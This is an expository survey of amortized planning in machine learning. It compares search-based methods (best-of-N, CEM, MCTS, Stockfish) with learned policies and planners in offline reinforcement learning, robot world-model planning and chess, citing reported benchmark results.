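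Best-of-4 selection from the unguided flow policy scored lower than Q-Guided Flow, while best-of-16 scored similarly or slightly higher. Combining guidance with best-of-4 selection matched best-of-16.

These comparisons did not control for compute. Zhou and colleagues report that best-of-N needs orders of magnitude more computation than guidance, but their published settings suggest a smaller difference. The flow takes ten steps, and the policy and both critics have hidden layers of the same size. If a gradient takes about as much compute as an extra pass through a network, guidance needs roughly 50 passes per decision, best-of-4 needs 48 and best-of-16 needs 192. On this rough count, guidance beat best-of-4 with about equal compute and came close to best-of-16 with about a quarter of its compute.

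Experiments with the method that used the gradient at the noisy action show the problem with action B. The method found actions with higher Q-values than even best-of-N selection, yet it scored nine points less than Q-Guided Flow on average. Of all the gradient methods examined, it produced the actions furthest from the dataset, and the critic's estimates are least reliable that far from the data. Q-Guided Flow has a milder version of the same weakness. Increasing its guidance weight improved results in most environments up to a point, but too large a weight pushed the actions away from the data and made them worse.

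The critic's quality also mattered more than that of the policy that supplied the starting point. When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on only half or a quarter of the data, performance fell on some tasks. Cutting the flow policy's training data by the same amounts made little difference, because guidance could make up for a weaker policy, though not for a critic that guided it in the wrong direction.

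### Training best-of-N selection into the policy

A flow policy needs several network passes for each action, and best-of-N multiplies that number by N. Flow Q-learning (FQL) removes the repeated passes by distillation. It trains a second network, the student, both to produce in one pass the action the flow policy would reach from the same noise and to maximise Q.

Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026) extend this in *GoldenStart* by amortizing the selection as well. For each training state, they draw ten noise vectors, run the flow policy from each and keep the vector whose action has the highest Q-value. A variational autoencoder conditioned on the state learns to generate noise like the selected vectors. At query time, its decoder generates one noise vector and the student turns it into an action, so there are no candidates to compare.

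Their analysis splits the result into a gain and a loss:

amortized value ≥ value with random noise + selection gain − L√ε.

The selection gain is how much value best-of-N would add if it ran on every query. The last term limits the loss from imitating best-of-N, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted noise and L is the maximum change in value per unit of noise. With a gain of 1.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5. If ε is above about 0.56, the bound guarantees no improvement. But all these values come from the critic. If the gain comes only from the critic overestimating some actions, as in the example with equally good actions, the bound can hold even though the behaviour does not improve.

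On ten OGBench tasks, GoldenStart averaged 47.1, against 38.5 for FQL. These scores are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who used different tasks. The gain was largest where several actions could work. With two cubes to move, GoldenStart scored 51.3 and FQL 36, while with one cube GoldenStart scored 95.6 and FQL 97. On six maze tasks from D4RL, an older benchmark, GoldenStart averaged 86.1 and FQL 83.5.

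GoldenStart took 0.51 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.42 for FQL and 0.97 for IFQL, a flow method that selects among candidates at query time. IFQL averaged only 21.8 on OGBench, but it beat GoldenStart on one of the humanoid mazes, with 69 against 45.0. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from the original FQL paper, and some of the differences are uncertain. GoldenStart's score on that maze, for example, has a reported spread of 19.7 points either way.

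They also built a small test problem in which only six crescent-shaped regions give reward. FQL has a weight that controls how closely the student must imitate the flow policy, and they reduced it in stages. At a weight of 100, FQL worked reasonably well. At 1, its return fell sharply because the student chose points between the tips of the crescents, where the critic wrongly predicted a high reward. At 0, the student was trained only to maximise Q, and its return was zero. GoldenStart was more robust because it learns from noise that the flow policy, trained on real data, already maps to high-value actions.

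Further training in the environment raised GoldenStart's average on five OGBench tasks from 49.4 to 88.6, and FQL's from 34.0 to 67.6. Much of GoldenStart's advantage at this stage came from a separate feature, a student that outputs a distribution of actions and so explores more widely. On a button puzzle, GoldenStart rose from 17 to 100 and FQL from 8 to 38. A version of GoldenStart with the learned noise but without the random action output finished close to FQL.

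## Robot planning: a learned planner against search through a world model

A critic summarises the future as one number for each action, whereas a planner predicts the future step by step. The planner uses a world model, a network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back into the model with another action produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of states. Because rollouts are simulated, the planner can compare thousands of action sequences before the robot carries one out.

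The context is the current state and a goal, and the answer is a sequence of actions. The objective is usually the distance from the predicted final state to the goal. Systems that work from camera images first encode each image as a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and the world model predicts future latent states. The robot executes part of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

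### Searching with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common way to search for a plan. With the settings that Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, used, it works as follows:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution for every number in the action sequence, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from these distributions.
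3. Roll each sequence through the world model and score its predicted final state.
4. Keep the 30 best sequences and refit the means and standard deviations to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 30 rounds are complete.
6. Execute the first actions of the resulting plan, observe the new state and start again.

Each plan takes 300 × 30 = 9,000 rollouts. If a rollout has five steps, the world model makes 45,000 predictions.

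CEM needs no gradients, but it does not guarantee a good plan. Suppose there is only one action, and the score keeps improving as the action gets larger. The best tenth of a standard Gaussian has a mean of about 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, so in each round the distribution moves by 1.75 times its current width and shrinks to 0.41 of that width. The moves add up to 1.75/(1 − 0.41), or about 3. If the best action is 5, the search stops well short of it however many rounds it runs, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts.

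### From planning to a policy

A policy network can supply a better starting point. In *Control as Hybrid Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to propose a distribution over action sequences, which a sampling planner then refined. In one test, a point had to reach a corner through a small gap in a wall. At first the policy's proposals were so uncertain that they hardly affected the final plan. They became more precise as data accumulated, and by the end of training the planner barely changed them. On the HalfCheetah running task, the combination did better than soft actor-critic or a CEM planner alone. However, the CEM planner did worse than in earlier publications, probably because Tschantz and colleagues gave it smaller settings.

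They suggest that a system could save computation by stopping planning once the policy is certain enough. But small corrections from the planner do not prove that the policy is right. The planner samples from the policy's distribution, and a narrow distribution keeps the search close to the policy's guess, as in the CEM calculation. A policy that is confident and wrong may therefore get little correction.

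Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, studied harder tasks, including a simulated robot with 20 joints. They first gave the planner the exact simulator instead of a learned world model. Starting from an uninformed Gaussian, CEM scored 13 at walking forward and 10 at reaching a series of poses, while well-trained policies scored about 480 and about 730. CEM did poorly even with a perfect model because almost none of the sequences it sampled did anything useful.

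A network that imitated typical movements, without knowing the task, made a better starting point. It scored 318 out of about 570 at walking backward on its own, and 472 when a sampling planner refined its proposals. On the pose task, the best score with this starting point was only 178.

Byravan and colleagues then tested whether a policy could learn to match the planner. During training, the planner chose half of the actions, and the policy learned from the resulting data by ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot did much better on the pose tasks while the planner was running, but the policy alone was only about as good as one trained without a planner. Byravan and colleagues then added a second loss that trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions. They report that, with this addition, the policy amortized the planning with no drop in performance.

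Tschantz and colleagues had run into a similar problem. A planner considers hundreds of actions but executes only a good one, so the recorded data contain few bad actions and the policy never learns to avoid them. They therefore trained the policy on the imagined rollouts too, including those the planner had rejected.

Byravan and colleagues show that distillation can work, but not that planning is always worth distilling. The imitation loss also improved the policy trained without a planner, so planning explains only part of the gain. On simple walking tasks, planning added little to a well-tuned policy.

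### LePlanner

Recent learned planners keep the world model and replace only the search. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) builds on LeWorldModel, a world model that encodes an image as 192 numbers. A plan has five blocks of five actions. The network proposes a plan, runs it through the world model, and uses the predicted states and their distances from the goal to correct the plan. It does this three times. Including the rollout of the initial plan, that makes four rollouts of five steps, or 20 predictions, compared with CEM's 45,000. LePlanner is semi-amortized, like the learned optimiser of Marino and colleagues, but it improves a whole sequence of actions instead of a single action.

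Bansal and colleagues used objective-based training, in which the network learned to reduce the predicted distance to a goal image. The gradient passed back through the world model, whose weights stayed fixed. The starting image and the goal came from the same recorded episode, with the goal taken from a later point. Because a planner can exploit errors in a learned objective, they added a penalty for actions unlike those in the recorded data. Training took about 89 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, excluding the world model's own training.

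The original loss scored only the end of the plan, which caused an unexpected failure on PushT, a task where the system pushes a T-shaped object into a target position. The controller succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes when it executed all five action blocks before replanning, but in only 52 per cent when it replanned after every block. Replanning more often lowered the success rate, despite providing more frequent observations, because each new plan aimed to arrive five blocks later and so postponed the arrival.

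For a goal one block away, the loss was the same for a plan that arrived at once and one that took all five blocks, because both ended 0.014 from the goal. In the closed loop, each replanning step cut the distance to the goal to about 58 per cent of its previous value, then added 0.041. The distance therefore settled at about 0.041/(1 − 0.58), or 0.10, and giving the controller four times as many steps did not help.

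The new loss uses the number of blocks q that separate the two images in the recording:

loss = d_q + ½ × (average distance after block q),

where d_q is the predicted distance from the goal after block q. For the same two plans, the loss is now 0.022 for the prompt one and 0.106 for the slow one. Success with replanning after every block rose from 52 to 94 per cent. Scoring the distance at q accounts for all of this improvement. The second term reduced drift after arrival, but not enough to change the success rate.

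Bansal and colleagues compared LePlanner with CEM on the same graphics processor and the same 50 episodes per task. The table gives LePlanner's success rate and its speedup over CEM per episode.

| Task | Success, replanning after each block | Success, replanning after all five | Speed-up over CEM, each block | Speed-up over CEM, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms (reach a point through a doorway) | 100% | 100% | 49 | 17 |
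| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36 | 7 |
| Reacher (move a two-link arm into position) | 100% | 100% | 18 | 4 |
| OGBench-Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 82% | 92% | 9 | 3 |

Some of these numbers are imprecise because they come from only 50 episodes. The paper's abstract gives 98 per cent for PushT, but that is the best result from eleven sets of episodes, which averaged 94.5 per cent. On the cube task, success with whole plans ranged from 76 to 92 per cent over six sets, and the table shows the highest result.

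CEM's own settings matter even more. On PushT, it succeeded in 34 per cent of episodes when it replanned after every block and in 90 per cent when it executed all five blocks. LePlanner scored 60 points higher than CEM in the first setting and two points lower, or one episode, in the second. With each method at its better setting, LePlanner leads by 94 per cent to 90, too small a gap over 50 episodes to show which is better. LePlanner's speed-up on PushT is 36-fold in the first setting, where CEM usually failed, and sevenfold in the second.

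CEM's poor result with frequent replanning may have the same cause as LePlanner's original failure. CEM commonly scores only the final predicted state, so each new plan can again postpone reaching the goal. If so, a better objective might also fix CEM's result without a learned planner.

Unlike many conventional solvers, LePlanner also does not keep improving if it runs for longer. When Bansal and colleagues ran a trained controller beyond its three refinements, the predicted result improved up to the fifth refinement and got worse from the sixth.

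### Reinforced Planning

Sommer and Schilling trained a smaller network, RP1, to improve plans. Its inputs are the current plan, a critic's estimate of how many steps would remain after that plan, and the gradient of this estimate with respect to the actions. It does not receive the image or the goal. RP1 outputs a change to the plan, and it refines the plan eight times using the same weights. This takes nine rollouts, including one for the starting plan.

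Sommer and Schilling tested RP1 on two world models, executing all five blocks before replanning. The table gives success rates in per cent for LeWorldModel. CEM appears twice because they ran it both with the distance between latent states as its objective and with a learned critic.

| Task | CEM, latent distance | CEM, critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
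| TwoRooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Reacher, within 0.1 radians | 98.7 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher, within 0.05 radians | 80.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0 | 77.7 | 85.3 |

On the easier TwoRooms task, CEM with the critic matched RP1, so the better objective explains all of RP1's gain over CEM with latent distance. On the other tasks, RP1 kept an advantage over CEM with either objective. On Reacher, CEM did worse with the critic than with latent distance, possibly because its thorough search exploited the critic's errors.

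The scores on the cube task are inflated. A robot that did nothing succeeded in 56 per cent of the episodes with nearby goals, because the cube was already close enough to its target. RP1 gained 36.7 of the remaining 44 points, or 83 per cent, and CEM with the critic gained 55 per cent of them. Bansal and colleagues used the same goal distance and time limit, so their 92 per cent on this task probably also includes many episodes in which the robot did not need to act.

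RP1 needs 1,000 times fewer rollouts than CEM, but with a single planner running it was only 13 times faster, because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's rollouts at once. When 50 planners shared one processor, there was less spare capacity and RP1 was 67 times faster. Sommer and Schilling gave CEM the budget used in earlier work and did not test it with fewer samples, so the speed-up over a well-tuned CEM could be smaller.

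Preparing RP1 also took a lot of computation. RP1 trains without running the robot or the simulator, but choosing which saved version of the networks to use took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, world model and goal distance. RP1 needs retraining for a new world model or goal distance, whereas CEM can use a new world model immediately.

### What a check against the model can catch

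Sommer and Schilling did not compare RP1 with amortized policies. They treat such policies as a different family because a planner checks each decision against the world model before executing it, whereas an ordinary policy makes no predictions at query time.

The check can catch errors in the plan but not in the world model. If RP1 proposes a plan that would carry the arm past the cube, and the world model predicts this correctly, the critic's estimate gets worse and the next refinement can change the plan. But when Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures on the cube task, they found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. Such a plan passes the check but fails on the robot, and more search would not help.

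A model can also wrongly predict failure. In one TwoRooms episode that Bansal and colleagues examined, the model predicted that the agent would stall against the wall, so a strict check would have rejected the plan. The real agent went through the doorway and reached its target.

Latent distance to a goal can be a misleading score even when the world model is perfect. If goal A differs from the current state by 1 in the first latent coordinate, and goal B differs by 2 in the second, A is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4 throughout the model leaves its predictions equally accurate but puts A at distance 4, so B is now closer. Sommer and Schilling prove this in general, which is why they train a critic instead of relying on latent distance.

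To correct the model, Sommer and Schilling ran RP1 in the simulator, added 3,600 of the resulting episodes to the training data, and retrained both the world model and the planner. Success on the nearby cube goals rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with LeWorldModel and, after two such rounds, from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with PLDM, the other world model. False grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel, but the researchers could not say when the planner would exploit new errors in the model.

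The argument also overstates the difference between a planner and a policy. RP1 executes its final plan whatever the predicted score, and takes 25 actions before it observes the scene again. A system using a policy could apply a stricter check by rolling the proposed actions through the world model once and switching to search if the predicted result was poor. It is unknown how much RP1's rollouts protect it, because RP1 was not compared with a policy trained on the same critic.

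### A policy that needs no rollouts

*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) moves all the planning into training. The tasks involve hidden states, such as an unmeasured disturbance, so the controller maintains a belief, which is an estimate of the state with its uncertainty. At query time, the controller updates the belief from the latest observation and evaluates a policy once.

Huh first trained a policy on simulated rollouts, then corrected it, starting with the last decision and working backwards. For each of many sampled beliefs, the method computes how the simulated future cost changes with the current action, while the policy makes all later decisions. If g is the slope of that cost and B is its curvature, the corrected action is

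u − g/B.

The method keeps the correction only if it lowers the cost in fresh simulations. It then uses regression to fit a new policy to the corrected actions. When the method corrects the preceding step, this policy makes the later decisions.

The main comparison is with a planner that optimises feedback rules for how later actions will respond to later observations. Huh also distilled this planner into a student policy that uses the same kinds of function as the corrected policy. The table gives average costs on the real system.

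| Task | Original policy | Corrected policy | Student | Feedback planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, regular noise | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| Docking, more noise late on | 4.093 | 4.028 | 4.060 | 3.954 |
| Two-link arm | 6.772 | 6.678 | 6.687 | 6.290 |

The student's cost was 1.8 per cent lower than its teacher's in regular docking, 2.7 per cent higher with late noise and 6.3 per cent higher on the arm. A student can outperform its teacher because the planner searches only a restricted set of feedback rules with limited computation, and fitting one function to many of the planner's answers may average out some of their errors. The corrected policy did slightly better than the student on all three tasks. On a fourth task, steering with thrusters, its cost differed from the planner's by 0.13 to 0.53 per cent.

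Much of the remaining loss may come from using a regression to store the corrected actions. In a simplified docking problem, where Huh could compute the optimum numerically, the corrected policy closed only 54 per cent of the gap between the original policy and the optimum. For the final decision, the corrected actions were nearly optimal at the sampled beliefs, but the regression lost some of that precision.

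Docking also shows that planning at query time does not help if the planner solves the wrong problem. The controller can use power on its position sensor to improve its measurements. A simpler planner fixes all its future thrusts in advance, so better measurements cannot change them and have no value in its objective. It used no power on sensing and docked successfully in about 36 per cent of regular episodes, compared with 83 per cent for the corrected policy. Docking results were just as poor with a well-tested numerical solver that reported success on all 98,304 of these planning problems.

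The policies took 1.4 to 5.8 microseconds per action, and the feedback planner took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds. Huh warns against treating the ratio as an algorithmic speed-up. The policies ran as compiled code on an ordinary processor, while the planners ran in a slower software framework, mostly on a graphics processor. The timings also leave out the belief update, which every controller needs, and the work of fitting and building the policy.

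Huh reports the times for some preparation steps separately. On the arm, the corrections took 9.3 seconds, while running the teacher and fitting the student took 82.8. In regular docking, the times were 5.1 and 313.4 seconds. These figures exclude learning the model, training the original policy and preparing the sampled beliefs. If preparation took only 9.3 seconds, the corrected arm policy would match the planner's total time after four decisions. The true number is higher, but the published times are not enough to calculate it.

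## Chess: networks that play without search

The robot planners searched through a learned world model, so the model's errors affected their plans. A chess program avoids this problem because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. The difficulty in chess is the number of possible move sequences. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30¹⁰, or 600 trillion, ways to play the next five moves for each side.

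The context is the position and the answer is a move. The objective is the player's expected score after that move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Nobody can compute this exactly for most positions, so programs estimate it by searching part of the tree of possible continuations. Stockfish, which usually wins computer chess championships, assumes that each side picks its best option and uses a small, fast network to evaluate the final position of each continuation it searches. A program that plays without search relies instead on what a network learned in training.

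### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source re-implementation, Leela Chess Zero, use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Their network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value predicts the result of the game. For each move it has to make, the program does the following:

1. Start at the current position and follow the moves with the highest selection scores until reaching a position the search has not yet evaluated.
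2. Run the network on that position to get its policy and value.
3. Include the value in the running average of every move on the path, seen from the side that made the move.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of simulations, then play the move with the most visits.

A common selection score is

Q + c · P · √N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its policy probability, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

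Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits to a position with three legal moves. The last two columns show roughly how the search would distribute its visits later if the average values stayed the same.

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Selection score | After 400 visits | After 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 193 | 446 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 171 | 1,077 |
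| C | 0.3 | 26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 36 | 77 |

The next visit goes to B, which has a low probability but a good average. With 400 visits the program still plays A, because the policy favoured A so strongly at the start. With 1,600 visits it plays B. Search can therefore correct the policy, but it needs more visits when the prior is bad.

### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero trains on games it plays against itself, using MCTS to choose the moves for both sides. After each game, training adjusts the policy towards the share of visits each move received and the value towards the final result. In the example with 400 visits, the policy target is 48 per cent for A, 43 for B and 9 for C, so the probability of B rises well above its original 10 per cent. The improved network then guides the search in later games, which produces better targets.

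This is distillation with a teacher that improves along with its student. It takes a lot of computation, since each position in a training game requires hundreds of network evaluations. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that computation by training new networks on stored games from an earlier Leela run, which had searched 600 positions per move.

A network trained this way is not trained to play without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out two mismatches. First, visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move. A network that reproduced the 400-visit target perfectly would play A, although B has the higher average value. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, but the network is weaker without search and reaches different positions.

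### Distilling Stockfish into a transformer

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's strength a network could learn from moves the engine had evaluated. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion action values, each an estimated percentage chance of winning. Without parallel processing, the labelling would have taken about 8,864 days (24 years).

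They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with up to 270 million parameters. The input is a position and one candidate move, and the output is a probability for each of 128 ranges of win percentage. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected win percentage. The network is a critic like those in continuous control, but there are only about 30 moves to compare, so the program can check them all and find the exact maximum.

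Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict either Stockfish's chosen move or the value of a position alone. In tests with small networks, the action-value version solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles, the position-value version 77.5 per cent and the move-prediction version 65.7 per cent. Much of that difference comes from the amount of data, because each position gives one best move but about 30 action values. A comparison with equal numbers of training examples largely confirmed this.

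Memorisation cannot explain the results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Networks of seven million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000 or a million. Larger networks trained on more data solved more puzzles. With the number of parameters fixed, adding layers helped up to about 16 layers but not beyond.

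### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, which have uncertainties of 15 to 25 points, and the percentage of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each program solved.

| Program | Search at query time | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 | 88.9% |
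| Transformer, 136 million | none | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, source of the training data | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
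| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s for each position | 2935 | 100.0% |

A policy network runs once per decision, but the value networks and the transformers run once for each legal move. For them, "none" means that they evaluate nothing beyond the immediate move.

If one player is rated D points above another, its expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The 270-million-parameter transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so it would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it. AlphaZero's policy network is rated 693 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and would score fewer than two points in 100 games against it. These conversions are approximate, because each rating summarises results against the whole field.

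The 412-point gap also understates how much better a solver can do. The version of Stockfish used for labelling divides its time equally among all legal moves, including obviously bad ones. When Stockfish can divide about the same total time freely among moves, it gains another 224 points.

Puzzle scores do not closely match playing strength. The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. Leela's policy network solved far fewer puzzles than the transformer but played equally well. A puzzle tests whether a program finds a winning sequence, while a game also depends on dozens of quieter decisions and on avoiding rare blunders.

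The comparison of computing time depends on the hardware. *CHSM8* (2026), which tests networks that play in a requested style, lists 23 milliseconds per move for the largest transformer. The version of Stockfish used for labelling takes about 1.5 seconds. At those speeds, the network would have to play roughly 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling alone took, which is about as many moves as there were positions in the training set. But Stockfish could play with far less time. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are impractically slow and would do badly in computer tournaments with limits on computation.

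### Why the human rating is so much higher

On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans. That is higher than Leela's 2858 in the table, but the two numbers belong to different scales. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool. Against bots on Lichess, the same transformer rated 2299. (The tournament figure is also 2299 because Ruoss and colleagues used the bot rating to fix that scale, so the agreement confirms nothing.)

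"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" suggests several reasons why the network's Lichess rating was 596 points higher against humans than against bots. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two pools and their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

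Ruoss and colleagues call an online rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think this overstates the evidence, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Engine rating lists use a third scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one such list in April 2026, but the opponents and time limits were different from those behind the 2895 rating.

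### Failures in play

The transformer's input describes the current position but not the earlier ones, so the transformer cannot detect when a move would make a position occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets the win percentage of such a move to 50. This prevents an immediate mistake, but the program still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

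The network also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whatever its length. In one game, the smallest transformer could force mate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five, because both moves fell in the highest range of winning chances. On the next move it might start a different plan, and over a long game these delays increased the risk of a mistake. A larger network would not solve this, because the fault is in the training target. LePlanner's original loss caused a similar problem, since it did not reward arriving sooner.

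The workaround used search, so the system that played on Lichess was not entirely search-free. If the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, the program used Stockfish to confirm the win and then played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

The network loses more playing strength in unfamiliar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-parameter network drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Ruoss and colleagues also could not rule out that opponents would find weaknesses through repeated play, as attackers have done with Go programs.

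### Stronger networks in 2024 and 2026

Leela's developers obtained better results with less computation by adapting the transformer to the chessboard. Ruoss and colleagues had given their transformer the position as a line of text. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) represented each of the 64 squares separately and let the network learn how pairs of squares relate, since a bishop's distant target can matter more than the square next to the bishop. They trained the largest version, which has 243 million parameters, on 500 million self-play games.

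*Chessformer* (Monroe et al.) made these relations depend on the position as well. The table compares its network, Leela-CF, with earlier ones. All ratings are on the scale where the 270-million-parameter transformer is rated 2299, but they come from separate tournaments. The uncertainty is about 10 points for the 2024 network and 36 to 40 for the Leela networks from *Chessformer*.

| Network | Method of choosing a move | Elo | Billion operations per move |
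|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | value of each legal move | 2299 | 427 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million | policy | 2347 | 12.8 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million | value after each legal move | 2385 | 256 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, 195 million | policy | 2096 | 12.5 |
| Leela-CF, 191 million | policy | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, 191 million | value after each legal move | 2466 | 152 |

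Leela-CF's policy plays better than the Ruoss transformer with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Comparing the values of all legal moves adds another 92 points, for a rating of 2466, but takes 20 times as much computation as the policy. That rating is still well below the 2858 that an older Leela network reached with 400 simulations.

A better network also strengthens an engine that uses search. Replacing the convolutional network with Leela-CF made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger, and versions with these networks beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Without search, the difference between the two policies was 278 points. The two figures use different rating scales, but search probably compensated for some of the older network's mistakes.

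Miłosz and colleagues tried to go beyond imitating search by training a released Leela network of the same design on games it played against itself without search, rewarding good results. To stop it from settling on a narrow set of moves, they added a penalty that becomes very large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that had substantial probability under the original policy. After 2,000 training steps, the best version scored 52 per cent in 1,000 games against the original, a gain of 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. Because they selected this version from many, the true gain may be smaller.

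Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lowered the rating by 258 points. The puzzle-trained network scored only 22 per cent against the original. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for playing strength when training a network, even though strong programs tend to solve puzzles well.

The original network performs worse as the required calculation gets longer. It solved 99.9 per cent of positions with a forced mate in one, 92.6 per cent with mate in three, 77.2 per cent with mate in four and 58.0 per cent with mate in five. The self-play training raised the mate-in-four figure to about 81 per cent.

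The network misses a few mates in one, which a program can find with certainty by testing every legal move against the rules. With 30 legal moves per position, that takes at most 30 tests, but an exhaustive search may have to examine about 27,000 sequences for mate in two and about 20 trillion for mate in five. Actual engines skip most of these sequences, but proving a mate still takes a lot of computation in exactly the positions where the network is least reliable.

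Some programs without search also beat programs that use it. *ChessLFM* (2026), a model described in *CHSM8*, gains about 310 points from a three-move search, but the search raises its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Two of the CHSM8 models, using a single pass, are still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search. The benefit of search depends on the network that guides it, so adding search to a weak network may help less than training a better one.

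### Looking ahead inside a network

A network may play well because it recognises patterns in the current position, or because its layers work out what will happen after a move. We cannot tell which from playing strength alone. The difference also matters for AI safety, because a network that learned to optimise internally might pose new risks.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines T82, the Leela network in the Ruoss tournament. Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as convolutional, but Jenner and colleagues identify it as a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each square, so researchers can investigate where it stores information about a future move.

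The test set contains about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because T82 solved them and a weaker Leela network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

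To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the run on the original. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the third move's target square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For each puzzle, they also recorded the largest effect from any of the 61 squares not directly involved. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

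They also traced how the information travels. The transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head often moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the weight for that pair to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the relevant heads from passing on information from the third move's target square reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases.

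A simple classifier (a probe) trained on the network's activations identified the target square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same type of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned.

### Look-ahead is not the same as search

The probe shows that the network contains information about a future move, and the interventions show that the network uses it. Neither shows that the network generates several lines of play, evaluates them and chooses the best, as MCTS does. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line in each puzzle and did not identify the full algorithm. They also favoured difficult tactical positions that the network solved, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same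 square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

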